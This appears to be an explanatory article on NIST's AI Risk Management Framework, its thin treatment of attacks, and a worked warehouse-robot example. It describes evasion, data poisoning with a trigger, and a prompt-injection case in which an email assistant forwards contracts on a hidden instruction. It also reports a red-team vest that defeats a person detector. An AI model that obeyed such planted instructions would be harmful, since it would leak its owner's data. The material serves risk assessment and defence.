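# The scope of AI risk management frameworks: attacks on AI systems and AI that acts in the physical world

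## What AI risk management frameworks are and what they cover

An AI risk management framework is a document that describes how an organisation can find, assess and reduce the harm that its artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause. One of the most influential is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released it in January 2023. The AI RMF is deliberately general, so that a bank that scores loan applications, a hospital that reads X-rays with software and a factory that runs robot arms can all use it.

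Some critics say these frameworks are too general to help much against deliberate attacks on AI systems. Others say the same about AI that moves machines or runs physical processes. Defenders answer that a general framework should stay general and leave the detail to specialised documents. Much of the dispute is about what the frameworks contain, and the most relevant passages in the AI RMF are only a few lines long.

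### What "risk" means

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of the probability that an event will occur and the magnitude of its consequences. The definition gives no formula, but many risk managers multiply the two quantities. By that method, a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss carries the same risk as a 10% annual chance of a $100,000 loss, because the expected loss is $10,000 a year in both cases. The consequences include harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as to the organisation itself, so a company whose software injures a passer-by has to count the injury even if the company loses no money.

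NIST acknowledges that both quantities are often hard to obtain for AI. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, and laboratory results may differ from results in use. A supplier may measure risk differently from its customer, or may not disclose its method. Metrics can also be oversimplified or gamed, or can "lack critical nuance". NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

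*Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST does not set a level. It recommends that organisations follow the law and the rules of their sector where these exist, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Two hospitals could therefore find the same error rate in the same diagnostic software and make opposite decisions about buying it, while both using the framework correctly. NIST comes closest to a fixed limit in its guidance on unacceptable risk. If severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the danger. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards.

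### A voluntary, outcome-based document

The AI RMF is voluntary. No US law requires companies in general to use it, and NIST does not inspect the framework's users or issue certificates. Companies still face some pressure to adopt it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that several US agencies refer to it and that Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

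It is also outcome-based, meaning that it describes the results an organisation should achieve and leaves the method open. One outcome is that an organisation has mechanisms for keeping an inventory of its AI systems. A small firm might use a spreadsheet for this, and a large one a dedicated database. A prescriptive rule would instead specify the method, such as "test the emergency stop every Monday and keep the results for five years".

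Leaving the method open lets one document serve organisations of every size and sector, and the document goes out of date more slowly than a list of techniques would. But it also lets organisations comply with little effort. If the stated outcome is that somebody has evaluated a system's security, a two-page memo and a six-month exercise with professional attackers can both satisfy the wording.

### From an Act of Congress to a change of name

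Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The mandate, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gave NIST two years to work with industry and other agencies on a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI. Congress wanted common definitions of safety, security, robustness, privacy, fairness and several other properties that are "common across all sectors", and it barred NIST from requiring particular technology products. Much of the framework's generality therefore comes from the statute. Under a separate clause, NIST *may* support research on how well AI systems withstand "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". The list of what the framework itself *shall* contain includes security and robustness but does not mention attacks.

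NIST asked the public for information in July 2021 and held a first workshop that October. On 13 December it published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), which borrowed its structure from NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework. The paper proposed a core of outcomes, profiles that adapt the core to particular uses, and "implementation tiers" to help an organisation judge whether its processes and resources were sufficient. Version 1.0 of the framework kept the core and the profiles but has no tiers, so it lacks a built-in scale for judging how thorough an organisation's risk management is.

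A first draft followed in March 2022 and a second on 18 August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) describes the second draft as a "living document" that can be readily updated. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and the first complete edition of its companion Playbook on 30 March, according to its *AI RMF Development* (2021). NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* reports that more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months.

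In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0.

At the end of September 2026, US agencies began to write "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". President Donald Trump ordered the change on 29 September in an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to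 draft a legal definition for Congress.

The new name covers the same technology. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of superintelligence (SI), which refers to the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. A NIST document about SI therefore covers loan-scoring programs and robot arms, as earlier NIST documents about AI did. In the technology industry, by contrast, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds.

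Usage is still mixed. The web page of NIST's SI programme, updated the day after the order, has an item headed "Using AI to Enhance Productivity" whose text begins "Using SI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### Seven characteristics and four functions

Version 1.0 has two parts. The first describes what a trustworthy AI system is like, under seven headings:

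- valid and reliable: it does the job it is for, and keeps doing it;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out how it works and who answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: they can see how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, but does not rank the others. The characteristics can conflict. Better privacy protection, for instance, may reduce accuracy. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to settle such conflicts, but warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

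The second part is the core, which lists what an organisation should do. It has four *functions*, or groups of activity: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These divide into 19 *categories*, and the categories into 72 numbered *subcategories*, each of which states one outcome. For example, MEASURE 2.7 is the seventh subcategory in the second category of Measure. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives the full set in tables and advises that it is not a checklist. An organisation may pick the subcategories that suit its needs and resources. Most users would begin with Govern, go on to Map, and then move back and forth among the functions for as long as the system is in use.

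**Govern** (6 categories, 19 subcategories) concerns the organisation as a whole. Senior leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, assign roles, have staff trained and decide how much effort to put into managing risk, based on the organisation's risk tolerance. The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, plans how to retire them safely, and prepares for failures in data or AI systems from other companies. One category, on workforce diversity, is part of the material that the White House has told NIST to remove.

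**Map** (5 categories, 18 subcategories) establishes the context. The organisation records what the system is for, where people will use it, whom it may affect and which components come from outside suppliers. MAP 5.1 covers the two components of risk, the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. It lists evidence for estimating them, including expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. Most of the tests under Measure deal with risks "as identified in the map function", so a danger missed during mapping may never be tested unless monitoring reveals it later.

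**Measure** (4 categories, 22 subcategories) is the testing function. The organisation evaluates the system against the trustworthiness characteristics before deployment and regularly in operation, using numbers where possible and qualitative judgement otherwise. People who did not build the system should take part in the assessment. Thirteen of the subcategories belong to Measure 2, which covers the characteristics more or less one by one. Under other subcategories, the organisation should document the risks that it will not or cannot measure, and consider how to track risks for which no metric exists yet.

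Under **Manage** (4 categories, 13 subcategories), the organisation uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, rank the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and choose a response to each serious one. It can reduce the risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it by dropping the use, or accept it. It documents any remaining risk for buyers and users. It sets up ways to override or switch off a system that does not work as intended, monitors the system after deployment, and plans how to recover from incidents and inform the people affected.

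Two kinds of supplement help organisations apply the core. The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions and, like the framework, is voluntary. A *profile* adapts the functions and subcategories to a particular setting. Some profiles cover a single use, such as hiring or fair housing, and others cover technologies used across sectors, such as large language models or cloud services. An organisation can also write a "current" profile of what it does now and a "target" profile of what it wants to do, then work on the gaps between them. NIST doesn't prescribe a template for profiles. The framework relies on profiles to make its general guidance specific, so much depends on which ones exist and how detailed they are.

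### The two ISO standards

Outside the United States, organisations often start from two standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk by adapting ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from which NIST also drew part of its definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records through which an organisation runs its AI work. Dhiman counts 38 controls (specific safeguards that an auditor can check) under nine objectives. An accredited body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, typically for three years with annual audits, whereas no one can be certified against the AI RMF. Certification covers the organisation's processes and does not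 show that a particular model resists attack or that a particular machine stops in time. It is also voluntary, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding law.

### The lines on safety and security

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the online edition of the chapter on the seven characteristics, devotes about half a page to "safe". It uses a definition from an ISO/IEC technical specification, under which AI systems should not "under defined conditions, lead to a state" that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". NIST says that systems operate more safely with responsible design, clear information for the organisations that deploy them, responsible decisions by users, and documentation of risks based on real incidents. It asks for "the most urgent prioritization" and the most careful handling where a system could kill or badly injure someone. The practical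 methods it lists are simulation, testing in the intended setting, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down or have a human step in. For anything more specific, it says only that AI safety work should "take cues from" established practice in areas like transport and healthcare and fit in with existing standards for the sector or application, none of which it names.

The framework covers "secure and resilient" in two paragraphs. A system is resilient if it can "withstand unexpected adverse events" or unforeseen changes in its surroundings or use, or if it can keep working through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A system is secure if it can maintain "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" through safeguards against unauthorised access and use. These are the classic goals of computer security, and they mean that outsiders cannot read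 the data, nobody can tamper with it, and the system is there when people need it. Security also includes "protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to, or recover from attacks". One sentence names common concerns, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. Another refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to an older NIST document, also called the Risk Management Framework, which covers information systems in general.

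An appendix to the AI RMF lists what earlier guidance could not do, including "comprehensively address security concerns related to evasion, model extraction, membership inference" and other attacks on machine learning. The list also includes accounting for the "complex attack surface of AI systems", meaning all the points at which somebody could attack them. So in January 2023 NIST sent readers with security questions to older documents while stating that those documents did not fully answer them. Critics can read this as an admission of a gap, but it is equally consistent with the defenders' view that NIST identified work for later companion documents.

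The core sets a higher bar for safety than for security and resilience. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is fairly demanding for a voluntary text. The organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The outcome in MEASURE 2.7 is only that security and resilience "are evaluated and documented", with no threshold for the system to meet. It is the only one of the 72 subcategories that mentions security, and none contains the word "attack". However, the subcategories on third-party components, monitoring and incident response all apply to attacks as well as accidents.

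### The main kinds of attack

An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, leak information or serve the attacker. Ordinary computer crime, such as stealing a password, can do the same, but the attacks below exploit the way AI systems learn from data and respond to inputs, so they can succeed even when every password is safe.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the input to an AI system to cause an error. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's software classify it as a speed limit sign, even though a human driver would still recognise it. The altered sign is called an adversarial example.

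In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker corrupts the data the system learns from. Suppose a manufacturer trains a camera system to reject cracked parts. If an attacker slips in pictures of cracked parts that have a small blue dot and are labeled "good", the finished system may accept any cracked part with a blue dot. It can still pass ordinary tests, because the test pictures contain no blue dots.

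*Prompt injection* works on systems built on language models, which take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read. For example, an assistant that sorts a manager's e-mail opens a message with a hidden instruction to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and follows it. The attack can work because the model receives the owner's instructions and the attacker's text in the same form and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

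The appendix to the AI RMF names other types of attack. In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. *Membership inference* reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which matters if the data came from, say, an addiction clinic. An *availability* attack makes a system too slow or unreliable to use.

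NIST (2026) published a draft of a fuller scheme on 9 November 2026. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

A definition of risk that starts from probability is hard to apply to deliberate attacks. Rain and dirt will make a stop sign unreadable at some rate, and a carmaker can estimate that rate by driving enough miles. An *adaptive attacker* studies the software, tries many sticker designs for the sign and keeps the one that works. If the carmaker retrains the software to ignore that design, the attacker can look for another, so the past frequency of misread signs is a weak guide to the future.

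### AI that acts in the physical world

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or run physical equipment. In a waterworks, for example, small industrial computers read the level in each tank and switch the pumps on and off. Engineers distinguish OT from information technology, the office computers that handle e-mail and invoices, because an OT failure can cause physical damage, such as a burst water main, that can't be undone by restoring a backup, as the loss of an invoice can.

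A *cyber-physical system* is a system in which software senses and acts on the physical world. In a driverless car, for example, cameras and other sensors feed the software, the software controls the steering and brakes, and the car's movement changes what the sensors detect next. The term covers the machinery as well as the computers, so the whole waterworks, with its pipes, pumps and controllers, is a cyber-physical system. Its OT is the part that does the computing. Neither term implies AI. Most pump controllers follow fixed rules that an engineer wrote. The waterworks would use AI if, for instance, the operator added a model that forecasts demand and sets the speed of the pumps.

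AI systems that act in the physical world fall within the AI RMF's scope. NIST defines an AI system as one whose outputs influence "real or virtual environments", and the definition in federal law, which now also serves for SI, uses the same phrase. But NIST suggests that a system may deserve lower initial priority if it interacts only with other computers and learned from non-sensitive data, such as "data collected from the physical environment". A model that learns from a waterworks' pump sensors and passes settings to a controller could seem to fit that description. NIST adds that systems without human users can have "downstream safety or social implications", which would presumably alert an attentive engineer, but one who overlooked this caveat could give the pump model low priority.

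The stickers on the stop sign are a security attack that creates a safety problem, because the car does not brake. Under the AI RMF, the carmaker would address the stickers in MEASURE 2.7 and the failure to brake in MEASURE 2.6, but neither subcategory refers to the other.

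## The four functions applied to a warehouse robot

A worked example shows how much of risk management the AI RMF covers and how much it leaves to its users. The company and all the numbers are invented. A distributor of car parts buys a mobile robot to carry crates from the shelves to the packing tables, in aisles where people also work. The robot has a front camera and a model, trained on photographs, that detects people. The robot brakes when the model detects someone ahead.

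The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second (m/s), a brisk walking pace. The camera, model and brakes need 0.3 seconds to react, and in that time the robot covers 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 metres. It then slows at 1.5 m/s², so its braking distance, the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, is 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres. Altogether the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. If someone steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead and freezes, the robot will still be moving at almost 0.8 m/s when it reaches them, even if the model detects them at once.

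About 500 times a day, the robot meets a person and should stop. The supplier reports that the model misses one person in 100,000. At that rate, the model would miss 500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005 people a day, or one every 200 days on average.

A small team at the distributor applies version 1.0 of the AI RMF because its successor is still a draft. The team uses twelve of the 72 subcategories and the actions the Playbook suggests for each.

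### Govern

Under GOVERN 1.3, the company needs a procedure for deciding, based on its risk tolerance, how much risk management a system requires. *Govern*, the NIST Playbook page on this function, describes a typical approach of multiplying estimated impact by estimated likelihood and placing the score on a scale such as red, amber and green.

The distributor also has a program that forecasts orders, so the team rates both systems from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, then multiplies the two ratings. The robot could break someone's leg, which rates 5 for impact, but this should be rare, so it rates 2 for likelihood. The forecasts are wrong nearly every week, which rates 5 for likelihood, but the errors only lead to a few hours of overtime, which rates 2 for impact. Both systems score 10, which is amber. A manager who relied on the score alone would give the possible injury no more attention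 than the overtime.

NIST's guidance is that risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention, so the team adds a rule that any system capable of seriously injuring someone is red, whatever its score. For a red system, the company requires tests by people outside the project and a director's signature. The rule follows from the framework, but the team had to invent the ratings, the boundaries between colours and the consequences of a red rating.

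GOVERN 6 concerns suppliers, and this robot has two, because its maker licensed the camera model from a software company. GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on the risks of third-party products. NIST suggests that these policies cover knowledge of the training data and of the system's assumptions and limitations, thorough testing, and clear instructions for use. The team therefore asks the maker which photographs the software company used for training, whether they included people who were kneeling or half hidden by a trolley, and how the company arrived at its figure of one miss in 100,000.

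The maker replies that the figure comes from the software company's own test photographs, which are confidential. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page on the next function, advises users to treat a supplier who hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. The team notes this, but it has little leverage as the buyer of a single robot. To get the answers, it will have to require them in the contract or find another supplier.

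GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case a supplier's high-risk product fails, and NIST suggests considering redundancy. One option is a laser scanner at ankle height that stops the robot for any object close ahead, regardless of the camera model's output. The team waits to decide whether to add one until it has estimated the risk.

### Map

For MAP 1.1, the team documents what the robot is for, where it will work, whom it may affect and what the company is assuming. NIST suggests analysing the setting, including safety concerns and the "physical environment". The environment matters for this robot because the floor near the loading door is wet in winter, and the robot can slow at only half the usual rate there. Its braking distance doubles to 1.5 metres, and its total stopping distance rises from 1.2 to 1.95 metres.

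People may also be moving while the robot stops. A person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.3 metres in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop on a dry floor, so the model has to detect them at least 2.5 metres away. On a wet floor, where stopping takes 2.3 seconds, the minimum detection distance is 4.25 metres. The framework contains no rule about which of these cases a robot must handle or how much margin to add. The team needs a stopping standard, and the best place to look is among the standards for robots and machinery.

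NIST also suggests looking for alternatives that don't use AI. A conveyor belt would need no person detector, but it would block the aisle. A fence would reduce the 500 daily encounters to almost none, but it would keep staff from the shelves they need to reach. If the other measures prove insufficient, the team will close the aisles to pedestrians during the two busiest hours. That would leave 300 encounters a day, or one miss in about 333 days.

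MAP 1.5 requires the team to determine and document the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST suggests that the company follow existing rules and also set a maximum level of risk, above which it will not deploy the system or will retire it early. The team finds no rule that gives an acceptable miss rate for this kind of camera model. It decides to accept at most one collision between the robot and a person in 20 years.

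The framework gives no reason for setting the limit at 20 years rather than 10 or 100. NIST leaves the exact thresholds to human judgement. *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023), the opening chapter of the framework, warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, so a limit of zero collisions is not automatically the responsible choice. The Playbook adds that the people who decide whether to go ahead should be independent of those with a financial stake in the decision.

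The team also has to decide whether its collision limit applies to each robot or to the whole warehouse. If the distributor buys ten robots, each with 500 encounters a day, it can expect a miss every 20 days instead of every 200. A limit of one collision in 20 years per robot would allow one every two years across the warehouse. The team applies its limit to the whole warehouse because the staff care how often they get hit, regardless of which robot does it.

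NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where difficulties in specifying risk tolerance remain unresolved. The Playbook says the organisation can consider a "no-go" decision if the risk is too hard to map.

For MAP 5.1, the team estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. It starts with the rate of one miss every 200 days. If misses occur at random and the warehouse runs all year, there is an 84% chance of at least one in the first year. Most people notice the robot and step aside, so the team assumes that one miss in 20 ends in a collision. That gives one collision every 200 × 20 = 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The injury could range from a bruise to a broken leg, depending on the load.

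Very little evidence supports the assumption that people will step aside. If one miss in five ends in a collision, the interval shrinks from 11 years to under three. MAP 5.1 lists incident reports and past uses among the possible evidence, and these might be enough for simpler machines. For this robot, the team would need records from warehouses with similar layouts, similar noise levels and workers equally used to robots. NIST also allows a colour scale or a simulation in place of a single estimate, but a simulation would need the same information about how people behave.

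The team also has to consider deliberate attacks at this stage, because the security tests under MEASURE 2.7 will depend on what the team maps. The warehouse manager thinks of a bored employee who tries to become invisible to the camera, and the IT manager thinks of an intruder who changes the robot's software. The team can reuse its estimate of the injuries for magnitude, but it has no data on likelihood, so it writes "unknown".

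### Measure

Under MEASURE 2.6, the most demanding of the twelve subcategories, the team has to demonstrate that the robot is safe, within the company's risk tolerance and able to fail safely. The safety metrics should reflect reliability, real-time monitoring and response times when the AI system fails, such as how long the robot takes to stop if its camera goes dead. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page on the function, has a fairly detailed set of suggested actions, which the team can adapt to the robot:

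- **Stress tests under likely scenarios and beyond known limits.** The team dims the lights, puts dust on the lens and overloads the robot's processor. The overload doubles the delay to 0.6 seconds, and the stopping distance on a dry floor grows to 1.65 metres.
- **Tests that resemble past incidents and near misses.** A forklift truck once nearly hit a worker who was kneeling at a bottom shelf, so the team puts a kneeling dummy there.
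- **Chaos engineering**, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest copes. The team unplugs the camera while the robot is moving. If the robot carries on using the last image it received, it does not fail safely.
- **A record of the conditions in which the robot has failed safely**, which the team should try to extend over time.
- **Safety statistics**, such as response times, periods out of service and injuries, for regular comparison with the risk tolerance.

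An engineer can plan a useful series of trials from these suggestions, but they do not specify how tall the dummy should be, what it should wear, how many times the robot must approach it or how far away the robot must stop. The suggestions for MEASURE 1.1, on choosing metrics, include defining "acceptable limits" for performance, which requires the number the team could not find under MAP 1.5.

The number of trials needed is a serious problem. Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that the model misses no more than one person in 100,000. The "rule of three", a standard statistical rule of thumb, requires about 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 independent encounters without a single miss. At 500 encounters a day, this would take 600 days, so the robot would be in service for more than a year and a half before the team could confirm the figure it had relied on when deciding to deploy it. Testing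 on recorded video would be much faster, but the lighting, clothing and camera angles in the recordings may not match those in the warehouse.

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. NIST recommends looking for "pockets of failures" where the consequences could be serious. Suppose five of the 500 daily encounters involve someone kneeling, and the model misses one kneeling person in 2,000. Those five encounters produce 0.0025 misses a day, half of the total, although they make up only 1% of encounters. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, as the supplier reported. A kneeling person is also less able to step aside, so the true share of misses that end in a collision may be well above one in 20.

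NIST has tried to develop more general test methods through its ARIA programme. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, describes the programme as combining model testing, red-teaming and field testing. This combination would suit the robot, but ARIA is not specific to any sector or task, so the team would still have to design its own person-detection test.

On the figures so far, the robot fails MEASURE 2.6. The team expects one collision every 11 years, and its limit is one every 20 years. The framework works here because the team set the limit before it had an estimate. If the team had set no limit, or had chosen one after seeing the estimate, the same robot could have passed.

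MEASURE 2.7 requires only that the team evaluate and document the robot's security and resilience. NIST's Playbook also suggests *red-team* exercises, in which specialists act as attackers, and metrics such as how often anomalous events occur, how long the organisation takes to respond, and the "time-to-bypass", or how long an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. It suggests using the exercises to check whether a system performs as well as its supplier claims, too.

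The distributor hires two specialists for a week. They print patterns on work vests and walk towards the robot, which is limited to a harmless speed during the trials. After six hours, they have a pattern that hides its wearer from the model in 30 of 100 approaches. The time-to-bypass is six hours, and the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test, is 30%.

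The team can record both results and satisfy MEASURE 2.7, but it cannot judge whether six hours is good or bad. It also cannot simply replace one miss in 100,000 with 30 in 100. The supplier's figure applies to people who are not trying to hide, and an ordinary failure rate is a poor guide to what happens when someone is trying to hide. To estimate the number of collisions, the team would need to know how often someone will wear the vest, which it has already recorded as unknown.

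NIST also suggests countermeasures, which the team can test against the vest. Authentication, which checks the identity of anyone logging in, would help keep an intruder out of the robot's software but does nothing about a printed pattern. Throttling limits how many queries an outsider can send to a model, but that wouldn't stop someone who studies an identical robot at home. Differential privacy adds random noise to protect the people in the training data, and watermarking deters theft of the data or the model. Only "robust ML approaches", methods that make the model harder to fool, address the vest directly, and the suggested action doesn't specify which methods to use or how well they have to work. Much of this advice seems to have been written for online services.

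The specialists also needed a list of attacks to try. The Playbook repeats the framework's short list of common concerns, which covers the vest as an adversarial example. It does not mention shining a bright torch into the lens, or using a life-size photograph of a person to stop the robot repeatedly. Whether the team tests for these depends on whether the people it hires think of them. NIST includes a public matrix of threats to AI systems among its references for MEASURE 2.7, but its suggested actions do not include working through the matrix. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation behind the matrix, has also written guidance on securing AI-enabled systems, which the team could consult separately.

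Adversa AI, a security company, pointed this out in its comments on the second draft of NIST's framework. It recommended extending MEASURE 2.7 and argued that adversarial testing needs a baseline to control its coverage and quality. It also offered its own list of standard vulnerabilities, based on an analysis of 5,000 academic works. Adversa AI does such testing and has an interest in seeing more of it, but the warehouse team would have found a baseline useful, and version 1.0 does not include one.

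The Playbook also has no rules on how long a red-team exercise should last, how much the attackers may know about the model, or whether they may try again after the team has improved it. IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, asked NIST for guidance that would define and distinguish the types of AI red-teaming. Without such rules, the distributor could have hired the specialists for only an afternoon, in which case they would probably have missed the pattern and the report would have looked better.

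### Manage

Under MANAGE 1.1, the team determines whether the robot achieves its purpose and whether the company should go ahead. The team decides against going ahead with the robot as it stands, so it looks for ways to reduce the risk.

Slowing the robot down is the easiest option. At 0.75 m/s it would stop in about 0.41 metres, a third of the original distance, and any collision would involve a quarter of the energy. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page on this function, gives limits on the speed of autonomous vehicles as an example of a safety measure. But the model would presumably fail to detect people as often as before, and the robot would deliver far fewer crates.

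The team returns to the laser scanner and assumes that it detects nine out of ten people whom the camera model misses, in time for the robot to stop. The scanner and the camera model would then both miss the same person once in 2,000 days, and a collision would occur once in 40,000 days, or about 110 years. This is well within the limit of one collision in 20 years.

The calculation holds only if the scanner works when the camera does not. If both draw power through the same cable or sit behind the same dusty cover, a single fault can disable both. For a similar reason, IAPS recommended that powerful generative models have several safeguards that fail independently, so that a common cause could not defeat them all. The scanner reacts to any solid object, so a pattern printed on a vest should not affect it, which is an advantage the team did not plan for.

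NIST also advises weighing risks against benefits, and it considers a human baseline necessary when AI takes over human work. The forklift that the robot replaces has hit one person in the past eight years. Even without a scanner, the robot looks slightly safer, at one collision in 11 years, but one accident is very weak evidence and the company has already set a stricter limit. It decides to go ahead with the scanner and to keep the robot away from the loading door in winter.

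Some other AI systems have a profile that gives more help at this point. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers the same subcategories for developers of large general-purpose models. Its minimum expectations include red-team testing and thresholds for unacceptable risk, and developers should check or update these steps before each major decision to proceed. Barrett and colleagues note that the profile does not contain all the guidance that particular industries may need, and it would not give the warehouse team a stopping distance. But a similar profile for mobile robots could at least specify which tests the team must finish before it makes its decision.

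MANAGE 1.4 calls for documenting the *residual risk* to downstream buyers and end users. NIST suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely reduced, and passing on the known limitations, the requirements for safe operation and any warning labels. The team writes a page for the staff about the wet floor, the kneeling workers and the vest, but leaves out the pattern itself.

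MANAGE 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The team cannot calculate this sum because it has a figure of one collision in 110 years for accidents but only "unknown" for attacks. The documentation is also intended for buyers and end users of the robot, which leaves out other people the robot could hit, such as a lorry driver who crosses the warehouse to find a toilet. The team therefore puts up a sign at the door, which goes slightly beyond the wording of the subcategory.

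Under MANAGE 2.4, the company needs a way to override or deactivate the robot if it behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. NIST suggests setting thresholds for switching a system off, planning for backup systems, investigating the causes of the problem, and setting criteria for returning the system to use. The company puts a red stop button on each side of the robot, gives every shift leader the authority to withdraw it from service, and keeps the old forklift in the building as a backup.

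Whenever the scanner stops the robot for a person whom the camera model has missed, the robot saves the image and logs a miss. This lets the team set a threshold: two logged misses within 30 days will take the robot out of service until someone has examined the images. If the camera model misses a person once every 200 days on average and the scanner catches nine in ten of those misses, the team should see about 0.135 logged misses in 30 days. If nothing has changed, the chance of two or more in a given 30-day period is about 0.8%. The Playbook recommends having such a threshold, but the team had to work out the level.

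Switching off a machine also takes more thought than switching off a program. A robot that loses power on a ramp may roll, and one that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it. NIST advises users to consider the consequences of deactivating a system, and a careful team would include these hazards. Machinery standards address how reliable the stop button itself has to be.

MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, incident response, recovery and change management. NIST adds that monitoring can help detect adversarial attacks and near misses as well as declining performance. It suggests repeating red-team exercises at set intervals and sharing errors and attack patterns with incident databases and with other organisations that have similar systems. The team would benefit from this sharing too, since the vest may already have turned up at another warehouse.

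Responding to changes will be the most frequent work. In December the distributor hires temporary staff, encounters double to 1,000 a day, and the expected interval between misses falls from 200 days to 100. The threshold of two logged misses then needs adjusting, because misses will reach it by chance about four times as often. In March the software company releases a new version of the camera model. The new version may well be better, but the team's evidence applies to the old one, so the count towards 300,000 encounters restarts from zero. NIST expects organisations to have a process for such changes but does not specify how much of the testing they must repeat for a new version.

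The table sets out what the twelve subcategories ask for and what the team had to look for outside the framework and the Playbook.

| What NIST asks for | What the team must find elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding how much risk management the robot needs (GOVERN 1.3) | The rating scale and what each level requires |
| Policies on suppliers and plans for their failures (GOVERN 6.1, 6.2) | Contract terms that oblige suppliers to disclose their data and tests |
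| A documented purpose, risk tolerance and estimate of likelihood and magnitude (MAP 1.1, 1.5, 5.1) | The acceptable miss rate, and data on how many misses end in a collision |
| A demonstration that the robot is safe and can fail safely (MEASURE 2.6) | The stopping standard, the test method and the number of trials |
| A documented evaluation of security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7) | The list of attacks, the rules for red-team tests and a pass mark |
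| A decision on whether to proceed and a record of residual risk (MANAGE 1.1, 1.4) | A way to combine the risk of accidents with the risk of attacks |
| A way to switch the robot off, and monitoring in use (MANAGE 2.4, 4.1) | The reliability of the stop button, the shutdown threshold and the retesting that each update needs |

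## The case for a general framework with specialised companions

The warehouse team had to look outside NIST's framework for a stopping standard, a list of attacks and several pass marks. NIST and the researchers who write supplements to the framework consider this division of labour sensible. They think a general core should set out what every organisation needs to decide, and *companion documents* should help with the decisions for one technology, sector or kind of threat. A companion document is any separate profile, taxonomy, control list or standard that organisations use alongside the core.

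### Why the core is general

In its 2021 concept paper, NIST wanted a resource for "the greatest number of individuals and organizations", whatever their sector. Those organisations need different tests. A bank needs to know whether its model turns down reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another. A hospital needs to know how many tumours its X-ray software misses, and a robot maker needs to know how far its robots travel before they stop. If NIST wrote five tests for each of the 72 subcategories in each of 20 industries, the framework would contain 7,200 tests, and any one company would need only 360.

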